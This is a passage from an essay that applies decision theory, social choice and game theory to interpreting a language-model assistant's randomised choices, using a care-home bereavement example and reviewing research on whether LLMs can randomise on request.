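In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called what Basel and Cora do "picking". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises their distinction in *Picking vs. Choosing*. People choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take. They pick when their preferences are symmetrical and they take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of someone who wants a sweet and may take one from a bowl of identical ones. She adds that picking requires symmetry but not triviality, so the gravity of the husband's death doesn't show that the assistant is choosing.

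It seems that an act can be reasonable even without a reason to choose it over the alternatives. In the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands halfway between two identical bundles of hay. Leibniz thought that there could be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, but *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) argues that taking one bundle is both possible and perfectly reasonable. The donkey has an excellent reason to eat, even if it has none to turn left, and the assistant likewise has an excellent reason to give a distressed woman some answer.

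According to *The Concept of Picking*, reasons don't settle a pick, so the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to them. In a language model, this process could be the random draw of a token or a habit of taking whichever option comes first in the prompt. The same paper distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The draw for the minibus seat is a lottery of this kind because the staff had a reason to make one resident's chance 70%, whereas the assistant's 70% needs no such reason if it merely picks between telling and comforting.

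### A small improvement

An agent may pick because it is indifferent or because it finds the options incomparable. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) describes hard cases in which reasons support each option, but weighing them against each other doesn't settle the choice. The care-home case, which sets honesty against a calm afternoon, could easily be one of these.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Call telling her T, comforting her C, and telling her with her daughter present T+. Suppose the assistant prefers T+ to T. If it is indifferent between T and C, it must also prefer T+ to C, and the share of telling should rise from 70% to 100%. If T and C are incomparable, it may still have no preference between T+ and C, and the share need not rise to 100%.

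*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a simple model in which incomparability can survive an improvement. One option ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and isn't 2 or more points behind on any. Suppose the criteria are calm, sleep and honesty, and telling scores (0, 0, 2) while comforting scores (1, 1, 0). The two are incomparable because comforting is too far behind on honesty to rank higher, and telling is ahead only on honesty. If the daughter's presence raises the calm score for telling from 0 to 0.5, telling is still behind on two criteria and the options remain incomparable. If her presence raises the score to 1, telling draws level on calm and wins. The test therefore needs a small improvement, because a large enough one can settle the choice whether the options were equal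 or incomparable.

The tester also needs to check that the assistant regards the change as an improvement, since it might think the daughter's grief would make things worse. The tester can check this by offering only T+ and T. Unless the assistant chooses T+ over T almost every time, a continuing split between T+ and C is not evidence of incomparability.

### Reading a preference off choices

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. As Danan notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, this is straightforward if we assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dropped this assumption and showed that choices can sometimes distinguish an indifferent person from an indecisive one.

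Eliaz and Ok's theory weakens a standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Both conditions apply to a person who marks every acceptable option on each menu. Under the standard axiom, an option x on the present menu must be acceptable if the person has accepted x on some menu that also contained y, and y is acceptable on the present menu. Under the weaker condition, x must be acceptable only if, for each acceptable option on the present menu, the person has accepted x on some menu that also contained that option.

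They also need a definition of indifference that works when some options are incomparable. The assistant is indifferent between two options only if every option that beats or loses to one does the same to the other. T and C fail this test if the assistant prefers T+ to T but not to C.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extend the idea to random choices. They start from a stochastic choice function P(x, S), the probability that an agent chooses option x from menu S, and define three ways an underlying preference could produce it.

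- P is *induced by indifference* if there is a complete and transitive preference such that P(x, S) is positive exactly when x is at least as good as everything else in S. (A preference is transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z.)
- P is *induced by lack of strict preference* if there is a transitive but possibly incomplete preference such that P(x, S) is positive exactly when nothing in S is strictly better than x. Indifference has Eliaz and Ok's meaning here.
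- P is *compatible with experimentation* if there is a complete and transitive preference such that the agent's most frequent choices are always among the best, a better option is never less frequent than a worse one, and an option ranks strictly above another if it is more frequent on every shared menu from which the agent ever takes the other.

Here are invented results for three assistants that each tell the resident 70% of the time when the only options are T and C.

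| Menu | Indifferent | Incomparable | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, C | T 70%, C 30% | T 70%, C 30% | T 70%, C 30% |
| T+, T | T+ 100% | T+ 100% | T+ 59%, T 41% |
| T+, C | T+ 100% | T+ 70%, C 30% | T+ 77%, C 23% |
| T+, T, C | T+ 100% | T+ 70%, C 30% | T+ 50%, T 35%, C 15% |

The weighted assistant gives T+, T and C weights of 10, 7 and 3, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight. Economists call this the Luce model, and softmax has the same form.

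Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a stochastic choice function is induced by indifference if and only if it meets two conditions. First, if an option has a positive chance of being chosen from a menu, it also has a positive chance of being chosen from any subset of that menu that includes it. Second, if the agent sometimes chooses x when the only options are x and y, and sometimes chooses y from a larger menu that includes x, then it sometimes chooses x from that larger menu too.

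The incomparable assistant violates the condition about pairs because it sometimes takes T over C and sometimes takes C from the menu of three, but never takes T from that menu. For choices that reflect only a lack of strict preference, Ok and Tserenjigmid use a weaker condition, under which x must have a positive chance of being chosen from the larger menu only if the agent sometimes takes x in a pair against every option it ever takes from that menu. The incomparable assistant meets this condition because it never takes T over T+.

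Under either definition, only one set of preferences fits the agent's choices, and an observer can identify it from choices between pairs. The agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when it always chooses x from the pair. The observer therefore has some basis for saying which outcomes are better by the agent's own standards, even though the agent's behaviour is random.

The condition for experimentation depends on the order of the frequencies as well as on which ones are positive. Option x comes before y if, on some menu, the agent takes x more often than y or at least as often as anything else. The condition holds if no chain of these links leads from any option x to an option z that the agent takes more often than x on every menu that contains both and from which it ever takes x. Every Luce model meets this condition, and the weighted assistant meets it with the ranking T+, T, C.

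Lack of strict preference also implies that an option sometimes chosen over each alternative in a pair will sometimes be chosen when all the options are available. An agent with several moral views can violate this. Suppose the assistant can also ask the resident to talk about her husband without saying where he is, and in each conversation it adopts one of two views at random. One view ranks telling first, asking second and comforting last, and the other reverses that order. The assistant will sometimes ask rather than tell, and sometimes ask rather than comfort, but it will never ask when all three options are available, because neither view ranks asking first. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an example with this structure to show that random utilities need not amount to lack of strict preference. A moral parliament that votes by proportional chances could produce the same pattern if its delegates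 didn't bargain, so offering all three options would help to distinguish it from incomparability.

### What the choices cannot identify

Under the definitions, the weighted assistant is also induced by indifference. All of its probabilities are positive, so a preference that ranks T+, T and C equally fits perfectly, even though the assistant chooses T+ over C 77% of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They discuss someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time, who meets the conditions for indifference but more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake.

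This is a serious problem for language models, because softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero. If we sample from the full distribution and apply the definitions literally, every model counts as indifferent among all its options. A tester therefore has to choose a threshold for "always", perhaps 98%, and the result may depend on that choice. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since a model that chooses telling in all 100 of 100 samples could still have a 3% chance of comforting.

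Truncating the distribution creates zeros that can be misleading. Suppose there is a third option, C+, in which the daughter is present for the comforting. The weights are 10 for C+, 7 for T and 3 for C. Under full sampling, the assistant takes C+ over C 77% of the time. With top-p sampling at 0.75, C+ alone exceeds the threshold, so the software drops C and the assistant takes C+ every time. In the other pairs, neither option exceeds 0.75, so the splits stay at 70/30 between T and C and 59/41 between C+ and T. The assistant now appears to find telling and comforting incomparable, since a clear improvement to comforting hasn't settled the choice. But its weights rank all three options, and the user created the pattern by changing a sampling setting.

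This example is an instance of Ok and Tserenjigmid's threshold Luce model, in which the agent ignores any option whose weight is too small a fraction of the largest. They show that every such model is both induced by lack of strict preference and compatible with experimentation. When they read the model as lack of strict preference, they recover a preference that ranks one option above another only if their values differ by more than a certain amount. An agent with this preference has a complete scale of value but can't detect small differences on it. That is quite different from the conflict between honesty and kindness that made incomparability plausible.

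The incomparable assistant in the table also fits experimentation if we suppose that it ranks T+ first, with T and C tied below, and tries C 30% of the time when T+ is available. It is odd that it never tries T, which it ranks equal to C, but the definition allows this. Ok and Tserenjigmid also leave aside mistakes, changing tastes, limited attention and deliberate randomness, so a successful fit doesn't rule out any of them.

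Everything so far assumes transitive preferences. If an agent can be indifferent between T and C, prefer T+ to T, and still be indifferent between T+ and C, then a continuing split doesn't show incomparability. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, finds incompleteness and intransitivity together in its data. It notes that the main theories relax either completeness or transitivity but keep the other, and that nobody has yet tested a model that relaxes both.

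A ranking can also have gaps because the researcher knows too few of the agent's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that infer only what follows from the preferences a person has already stated. If the person has stated few, many pairs remain unranked, although the person might rank them immediately if asked.

### What the assistant still has to get right

Under the permission reading, the assistant should never do what it considers impermissible when a permissible option is available. Suppose it could also tell the resident that her husband is on his way. If it calls this impermissible whenever a tester asks, but does it in 4 replays out of 100, it has done something wrong by its own standards, however it divides the other 96. A test must record both its verdicts and its choices to detect this failure.

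Whether incomparable options are permissible depends on a further principle. Peterson considers the view that an act is right if no alternative is determinately better. On this view, T and C are both entirely right, and their incomparability doesn't support degrees of rightness. He also considers the view that an act is wrong unless it is determinately at least as good as every alternative. If T and C are incomparable, both are wrong on this view, and the assistant can't meet the demand whatever it does.

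Indifference and incomparability both rule out choosing a dominated option. If the assistant prefers T+ to T, it should not choose T when T+ is available, whatever other options are on the menu. Indifference also requires that, if one of two equally good options is improved, the assistant choose the improved one over the other.

None of these readings constrains the exact split. If the assistant is only picking, it could go from 70/30 to 40/60 when the tester swaps the order of the options without being at fault, whereas a credence should not move at all. Picking could therefore be used to excuse any order effect. Checking dominance limits this excuse, because an assistant that prefers T+ to T should take T+ whether it comes first or second in the prompt.

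### Losing out one step at a time

Splitting probability between incomparable options can leave an agent worse off when choices come in sequence. Say an agent holds A+, an improved version of A. Someone offers to swap A+ for B and, if the agent accepts, then offers to swap B for A. The agent finds B incomparable with both A+ and A, so it accepts each offer with probability 0.5. It therefore has a 0.25 probability of ending up with A, which is worse than the A+ it started with.

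In the care home, the assistant might plan to tell the resident in the afternoon with her daughter present. The staff then ask whether it would rather just comfort her, in which case the daughter can go home. An hour later, with the daughter gone, they ask whether it would rather tell her after all. Each time, the assistant chooses between incomparable options, but the resident may end up hearing the news alone, an outcome the assistant would never have chosen if the staff had offered all three options at once. An indifferent assistant would refuse the first swap because it prefers telling her with her daughter present to just comforting her.

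Foresight alone may not help, because even if the assistant predicts that sending the daughter home leads to an even chance of C or T, it may find this gamble incomparable with T+ too.

One reply is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A+ it refuses A. Another is resolute choice, in which the agent settles on a whole plan at the start and carries it out. It can keep A+, swap to B and stay there, or swap to B and then to A. The plan that ends in A is worse than keeping A+, so the agent discards it and picks between the other two. Critics often object that resolute choice can mean acting against one's present preferences. The objection has little force here, since the agent has no preference between B and A when the second offer comes.

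Under both replies, the assistant can choose differently from the same menu at different times. In a fresh conversation, it may pick either T or C, but after turning down T+ it always takes C. An auditor who didn't know the history would conclude that it strictly prefers C to T. Ok and Tserenjigmid's method can't represent this effect of history, because P(x, S) depends only on the option and the menu.

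The replies also require memory. Within one conversation, the transcript can supply it. But if the staff's two questions arrive in separate conversations and nothing carries over, the assistant has no record of what it turned down or planned, and the 0.25 chance returns. The staff could pass on a note, but it would have to include the rejected option as well as the decision: not only "Comfort her this afternoon", but also that the assistant could have told her with her daughter there. Ullmann-Margalit remarks that we can usually give an adequate account of someone's life without mentioning the options they didn't take, and ordinary care notes probably leave such options out too.

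Without a note, the assistant could settle every such case the same way, for instance by always comforting. This works, but the assistant then behaves as if it had a complete ranking with comforting at the top. If a model without memory randomises instead, the exact split matters after all. When it favours telling with probability q at each step, the resident hears the news alone with probability q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 at 70/30 and 0.0475 at 95/5.

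## The probability as a mixed strategy

An assistant that picks arbitrarily between options can use any probabilities, but one that follows a mixed strategy needs the right probabilities, because the wrong ones defeat the purpose of randomising.

### An inspection game

Suppose the care-home assistant also handles expense claims from agency staff. It can pay a claim at once or check it first. Checking always exposes a lie but takes time, which lowers the assistant's payoff by 1. Paying a false claim lowers its payoff by 4. A claimant who makes a false claim gains 2 if the assistant pays it at once and loses 3 if the assistant checks it. In each cell below, the assistant's payoff comes first.

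| | Honest claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1, 0 | −1, −3 |
| Pay unchecked | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the assistant always checks, claimants stay honest and the checks achieve nothing. If it never checks, they lie every time and it should start checking. Both sides randomise in the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own.

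If the assistant checks with probability $c$, a false claim is worth on average

$$2(1-c) - 3c = 2 - 5c$$

to the claimant. An honest claim is worth 0, so the claimant is indifferent between lying and honesty when $c$ is 0.4. If claimants lie with probability $f$, paying unchecked costs the assistant $4f$ on average, which equals the cost of a check when $f$ is 0.25. In equilibrium, then, the assistant checks 40% of claims and claimants lie 25% of the time.

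Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If a caught claimant loses 8 instead of 3, the assistant should check only 20% of claims, and claimants still lie 25% of the time. If an undetected lie costs the assistant 10 instead of 4, it should still check 40%, but claimants lie only 10% of the time. Under the original payoffs, the assistant's credence that a given claim is false is 0.25, which leaves it indifferent between checking and paying, so its 0.4 probability of checking doesn't measure its doubt about the claim.

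In equilibrium, randomising gives the assistant no advantage over checking every claim, since it loses 1 per claim on average either way. Randomising helps when claimants can learn the policy beforehand, perhaps by testing another copy of the same model. The assistant then loses 1 per claim if it checks every claim and 4 if it checks none. If it checks 41% of claims, honesty is the better choice for claimants, and the assistant loses only 0.41 per claim. But if it checks 39%, every self-interested claimant lies, and its average loss is 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4 = 2.83.

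### What the 0.4 describes

Economists disagree about what a mixed strategy represents. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, present the equilibrium as a steady state in which either probabilistic rules govern the players' choices or the players are unsure what their opponents will do. On the first account, the assistant makes a random draw to decide whether to check each claim. On the second, which is associated with Robert Aumann, the 0.4 is a belief that claimants hold about the assistant. The assistant may have a definite reason for every check, as long as claimants can't tell which claims it will check.

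John Harsanyi showed how such reasons could produce the right frequency. Suppose the cost of a check is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, depending on how busy the system is, and only the assistant knows the current cost. If claimants lie 24.5% of the time, paying unchecked costs 0.98 on average, so the assistant checks whenever a check costs less than that, which is 40% of the time. The assistant almost always strictly prefers one option, but to claimants it seems to randomise. As the variation in cost shrinks, the rate of lying approaches 25%.

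In John Nash's population interpretation, 40% of assistants might always check and the other 60% never do. A claimant who meets one of them at random faces the same risk as if each assistant checked 40% of the time. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats the two populations as equivalent.

The accounts are no longer equivalent if a tester can replay the same claim to the same assistant. An assistant that randomises deliberately would check in about 40 replays out of 100. Each member of Nash's divided population would give the same answer every time, and so would Harsanyi's assistant if the tester also held the cost of checking fixed. Aumann's account implies nothing about replays.

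Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists don't use "strategy" in its conventional sense. One of his concerns about mixed strategies is that people rarely think of themselves as deciding by lottery, and look for a reason for what they do. The equilibrium provides no such reason, since a player who is indifferent between two actions loses nothing by abandoning the prescribed odds. Harsanyi's hidden factors provide reasons, but the model then omits whatever determines the choice. Aumann's interpretation of the probabilities as beliefs avoids both problems but no longer predicts what a player will do. Rubinstein himself views an equilibrium strategy as describing a plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. On that view, we can't interpret the assistant's 0.4 without knowing what claimants expect and want.

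*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* partly answers the worry about indifference. In its version of a game, each player privately estimates the chance that the opponent will find out the player's own strategy, and almost every player then has a strict preference about what to do. This fits language models fairly well, because anyone with access to a copy can estimate its policy by sampling.

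### Randomising to make up for forgetting

Randomising can also help an agent who has no opponent. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example, the absent-minded driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver must pass the first exit on a motorway and take the second to get home. The exits look identical, and at each one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier exit. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1.

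A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. A driver who continues with probability $p$ at each exit expects

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which is highest when $p$ is 2/3, giving 4/3. The two draws must be independent. If the driver tosses one coin before setting off and obeys it at both exits, the result is always 0 or 1, and the second exit is out of reach.

Whether the driver should keep to this plan is a well-known puzzle. Someone following it reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so on arriving at an exit they might believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If they use this belief to choose a new $p$ for the whole journey, the best value is 1/3, even though they have learned nothing unexpected. Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only the present choice. If the driver would continue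 with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now and continuing both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so there is no reason to change the plan. As in the inspection game, the driver is indifferent on each occasion even though the odds matter to the plan as a whole.

The care-home assistant could face a similar problem. Say the resident asks for her husband twice a day, in conversations that share no memory, and the staff want her to hear the truth exactly once a day. An assistant with a fixed answer always fails. If it tells her the truth with probability $p$ each time, it succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.42 for 70/30. A 70/30 policy would therefore beat any fixed answer, but an even split would be the best mixture. A note in the resident's file recording whether she had been told that day would work better than any of these policies.

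### Fair draws

In the minibus case, the draw itself is supposed to be good for the people involved. In a simpler version, Ada and Bea have equal claims to the last seat. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair lottery between two such people can be strictly better than giving the good to either one, because the lottery gives each of them a chance.

This conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, if two options are equally good, they remain equally good after we mix each with the same third option at the same odds. Let A be "Ada gets the seat" and B "Bea gets the seat", and suppose that A and B are equally good. Mixing each of them half and half with B gives

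$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B \sim \tfrac{1}{2}B + \tfrac{1}{2}B = B$$

where ∼ means "is as good as". So the lottery is no better than simply giving Bea the seat.

Defenders of expected utility usually reply that the outcomes are incompletely described. "Bea gets the seat after a fair draw" may be worth 1.2, while "Bea gets the seat because the staff chose her" is worth 1. If the same goes for Ada, the draw is worth 1.2, and preferring it breaks no axiom. But adding details to the outcomes could excuse any inconsistency. The philosopher John Broome would allow two descriptions to count as different outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness seems to pass that test, but the colour of the coin would not.

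In Mark Machina's 1989 example, a mother has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance, and a second toss would cancel the result of the first. Her refusal fits her preferences if they depend on what has already happened, or if fairness is part of the outcome, which now includes the fact that Abigail won the treat fairly.

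Broome also explains why chances might matter. On his account, some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning duties owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Since the staff can't divide a minibus seat, they can divide the chance of getting it. A chance is only a partial substitute for the seat, and Broome thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. If one resident needed the minibus to reach a hospital, the staff should probably give her the seat.

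No similar reason supports a lottery over whether to tell the bereaved resident about her husband. The truth isn't scarce and she isn't competing with anyone for it, so the assistant doesn't owe the 30% chance of comfort to anyone else.

### One policy and many people

A deployed model handles the same kind of case many times, so its probability is also a frequency across people. If 1,000 women with the same history ask the same question, a model with a 70/30 policy tells about 700 of them the truth and comforts about 300. This violates a basic demand of justice, that like cases be treated alike. If a daughter asks why her mother was among the 300, the only explanation is a random draw.

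With scarce goods, though, people in the same position can't all get the same outcome. A lottery at least gives them the same chance. The staff could use a fixed tie-breaking rule instead, but *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes two problems with this when many decision-makers use similar systems. If they all consistently favour the same candidates, they can't learn how the others would have done, and a person whom one system wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere.

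Suppose the assistant slightly underestimates the claims of residents who say little. If it always gives the seat to whoever has the strongest estimated claim, a quiet resident could miss every outing, and moving to another home that uses the same model wouldn't help her. A weighted draw would sometimes give her the seat, but it would also sometimes give it to someone with a weaker claim, which is a drawback when the estimates are accurate and the claims very unequal. The case for randomising is therefore strongest when a good is scarce, claims are close and the estimates are unreliable.

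### When training aims at a mixture

In the examples so far, somebody decides how one agent should behave. Developers also have to combine many people's preferences, and the combined preferences can form a cycle. For example, 100 carers might rank three ways of answering the resident: telling her, comforting her, and asking her to talk about her husband.

| Carers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
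| 45 | Tell | Ask | Comfort |
| 40 | Ask | Comfort | Tell |
| 15 | Comfort | Tell | Ask |

Telling beats asking by 60 to 40, asking beats comforting by 85 to 15, and comforting beats telling by 55 to 45, so whichever fixed answer the developer chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

A maximal lottery is a way of choosing that avoids this. Let $M(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the share who prefer $b$ to $a$. A distribution $p$ over the options is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution $q$,

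$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b) \geq 0$$

so that no other distribution wins against it on balance. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 20, 70 and 10 points, so the maximal lottery tells her with probability 0.7, comforts her with probability 0.2 and asks her about him with probability 0.1.

As in the inspection game, this 0.7 depends on margins elsewhere, here the margin by which asking beats comforting. It is neither the share of carers who would tell her (only 45 of them rank telling first, and 55 prefer comforting to telling) nor anyone's confidence that telling is right. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a maximal lottery that mixes in this way as a record of unresolved disagreement.

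Standard training from human feedback would give a different result with the same carers. It fits a single score to people's comparisons between replies, then trains the model to produce replies that score highly. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a flexible enough score, this ranks replies by their Borda scores, meaning how often each one wins against a randomly drawn alternative. In our example, asking has 125 wins, telling has 105 and comforting has 70. A model trained to fully maximise the score would therefore ask her about him every time, although the maximal lottery chooses that reply least often. In practice, developers also penalise the model for departing from its starting point, so it may keep some of its earlier spread across replies.

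Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a game between two policies, each trying to produce the reply that people prefer. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best against its toughest rival $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a reply from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a single prompt with finitely many replies and no penalty for leaving the starting model, the solution is the maximal lottery. The model's output distribution is then itself the answer to the problem, and sharpening it by lowering the temperature would make it wrong.

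In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They asked it to choose a favourite colour from red, blue and green, and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. When the population's preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the model trained with a method from the Nash learning family chose each colour about a third of the time. With standard training it chose only green, although nothing in the preferences favoured green. In another test, three people in five ranked blue first. The model almost always chose blue after training with the Nash method, but after standard training it chose red, the colour with the highest Borda score.

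These experiments confirm the theory in a setting built to match it, with one prompt and three one-word answers. Real preferences may not require a mixture. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single reply exactly when one reply beats each of the others by a majority. A cycle among some of the replies doesn't always require mixing. In one of their examples, three replies form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% support, so the equilibrium is always to give the fourth.

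Liu and colleagues also show that, again assuming no ties, a mixed equilibrium must include at least three replies. If telling and comforting are the only options, the maximal lottery gives probability 1 to the one that a majority prefers. The original 70/30 care-home split therefore can't be the solution to a two-option choice unless people are exactly evenly divided.

They expect mixing to be normal for open-ended replies. Under their model of random rankings, with a fixed number of people, the probability that any reply beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of replies grows. For three people, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of replies. But many of those replies could be different wordings of the same advice. A model that chose at random among twenty gentle ways of telling her the truth would be using a mixed strategy in their sense,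 but it would still tell her the truth 100% of the time.

### What a mixed strategy demands

If the assistant's probability is a mixed strategy, it has to be the right probability for its purpose. In the inspection game, even a small error can matter a lot, since moving from 41% to 39% multiplies the assistant's loss by almost seven. Precision matters less in a fair draw, where a resident with a 69% chance instead of 70% has hardly any complaint. Broome's theory also provides no method for measuring claims that finely.

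Repeated draws may also need to be independent. An assistant that checks exactly four claims in every ten has the right average, but a claimant who counts the checks can lie safely after the fourth. In the twice-a-day problem, using the same random seed (the number that starts a computer's random sequence) for both conversations could produce the same answer both times, and the assistant would then fail just as it would with a fixed answer. Over a season of minibus outings, however, a quota might be fairer than independent draws. With ten outings and a 70% chance at each, the favoured resident could get only four seats, whereas a rota could guarantee her seven.

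The choices must also be unpredictable, because a sequence can look statistically random even when an opponent knows it. A claimant who can run the same model with the same prompt and seed can predict the choice, so the assistant's 40% gives no protection. For a fair draw, the main requirement is that the staff can't predict or influence the result before they commit to it.

Finally, nobody should draw again because they dislike the result. Many chat interfaces let a user regenerate a reply. If a relative of the resident with the 30% chance ran the minibus draw up to five times, that resident would have an 83% chance of winning at least once. Taking a majority vote over many samples distorts the odds in the opposite direction, because it gives the favoured resident the seat almost every time.

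### Can language models randomise on request?

Most models that researchers have tested randomise badly without help. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate requests. All eight models jumped from almost never answering "1" to almost always answering "1" as the stated probability passed 50%, and raising Gemini's temperature to 2 made essentially no difference.

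*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a similar failure on a wider range of distributions. When each number was requested separately, 10 of 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that models can often describe a distribution accurately in one reply even when repeated samples collapse onto a single output. The models it compared sampled worse than their versions from before instruction training, and each further stage of that training widened the gap.

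*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports the most detailed test, in which six newer models were given nine target probabilities between 1% and 99%. When the models reasoned without a randomising tool, their frequencies missed the targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average, and they nearly always took the likelier action if the two probabilities were unequal. With a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, roughly what perfect randomising would produce in samples of that size.

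Given these results, if one of these models had decided to tell the care-home resident with probability 0.7 and had no randomising tool, it would probably have told her in nearly all 100 replays. An actual 70/30 split is therefore some evidence against a deliberate mixed strategy. Transcripts showing the assistant requesting a random number and telling her whenever it was below 0.7 would be evidence for one.

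When a model can see its earlier choices, its overall frequencies come closer to the requested odds, but the choices are no longer independent. Foster had models make ten choices in a row with even odds, and every one of Gemma 4's 48 sequences contained exactly five of each action. Independent draws would split evenly in only about a quarter of sequences. Asking for many draws in a single reply causes a similar problem. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the first numbers in such batches don't follow the requested distribution, even when the batch as a whole comes fairly close.

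Choosing the right odds is a separate skill, which Foster tested with a game called matching pennies. One player wins by matching the other's action, and the other wins by not matching. Raising the first player's prize for matching on one action should change only the opponent's odds, and the first player should keep choosing each action half the time. Instead, all six models favoured the action with the bigger prize. At the largest prize they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Many of the replies Foster read contained a correct derivation of the equilibrium followed by an argument for a single action. An assistant with this habit would check more claims when lies did it more harm, although only the claimants' payoffs should affect how often it checks.

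The tool didn't always help here, because the models could decline to use it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions in the games with the larger prizes. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their past choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

An average close to the target can also hide fixed choices. When the prizes were symmetrical and Gemma 4 played the matcher without the tool, all 1,440 of its replies chose the action listed first in the prompt. Foster had balanced the order of the actions, so each was chosen exactly 50% of the time. Harsanyi's account allows an irrelevant detail to settle each choice, but only if opponents can't see it. In a minibus draw run this way, the resident listed first would always get the seat, so whoever wrote the prompt could choose the winner.

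Developers can train models to randomise better. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from mathematical distributions. Sampling error typically fell by a factor of two to four on types of distribution left out of the training, though some models became worse at arithmetic reasoning. A model trained this way might produce a deliberate 70/30 split without calling any tool, so a tester could no longer treat the lack of a visible draw as evidence against a mixed strategy.

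## The probability as noise, and what training makes it track

A 70/30 split that nobody intended may be noise. But "noise" can mean at least three things, and taking more samples helps with only one of them.

Sampling noise comes from the random draw of tokens. It averages out, so with enough replays a tester can estimate the assistant's probability of telling the resident as precisely as they like. More replays don't remove sensitivity to question form. Suppose the assistant tells her 90% of the time when the prompt lists telling first and 50% of the time when it lists comforting first. A tester who uses each order equally often gets an average of 70%. Ten thousand more samples would make the estimates of both rates more precise, but wouldn't reduce the difference between them.

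The response error hypothesis is that the assistant puts a stable value on each option, but something disturbs the comparison each time, so it sometimes picks the option it values less. Nobody can observe this error directly, so a tester has to infer it from the pattern of choices.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate what averages out from what doesn't. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels and asked for dollar amounts. One question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Another asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. If flight X is worth $300 to someone, flight Y is worth $250, and both cost $200, then Y would have to become $50 cheaper. Ford and colleagues write each answer as

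$$Y = m + \delta + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the answer implied by the best-fitting set of values, $\delta$ is a persistent discrepancy, and $\varepsilon$ is variation that averages to zero over repeated calls. Large discrepancies remained after averaging, particularly between the two types of question. These models were estimating somebody else's preferences about travel and housing, which is a long way from a moral verdict. But the same formula describes the care-home example, where the order of the options moves the answer 20 points above or below 70%.

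### Values with error around them

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of response error in the 1920s, and R. Duncan Luce proposed a close relative in 1959. In these random-utility models, the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their values, divided by the scale of the noise:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{s}\right)$$

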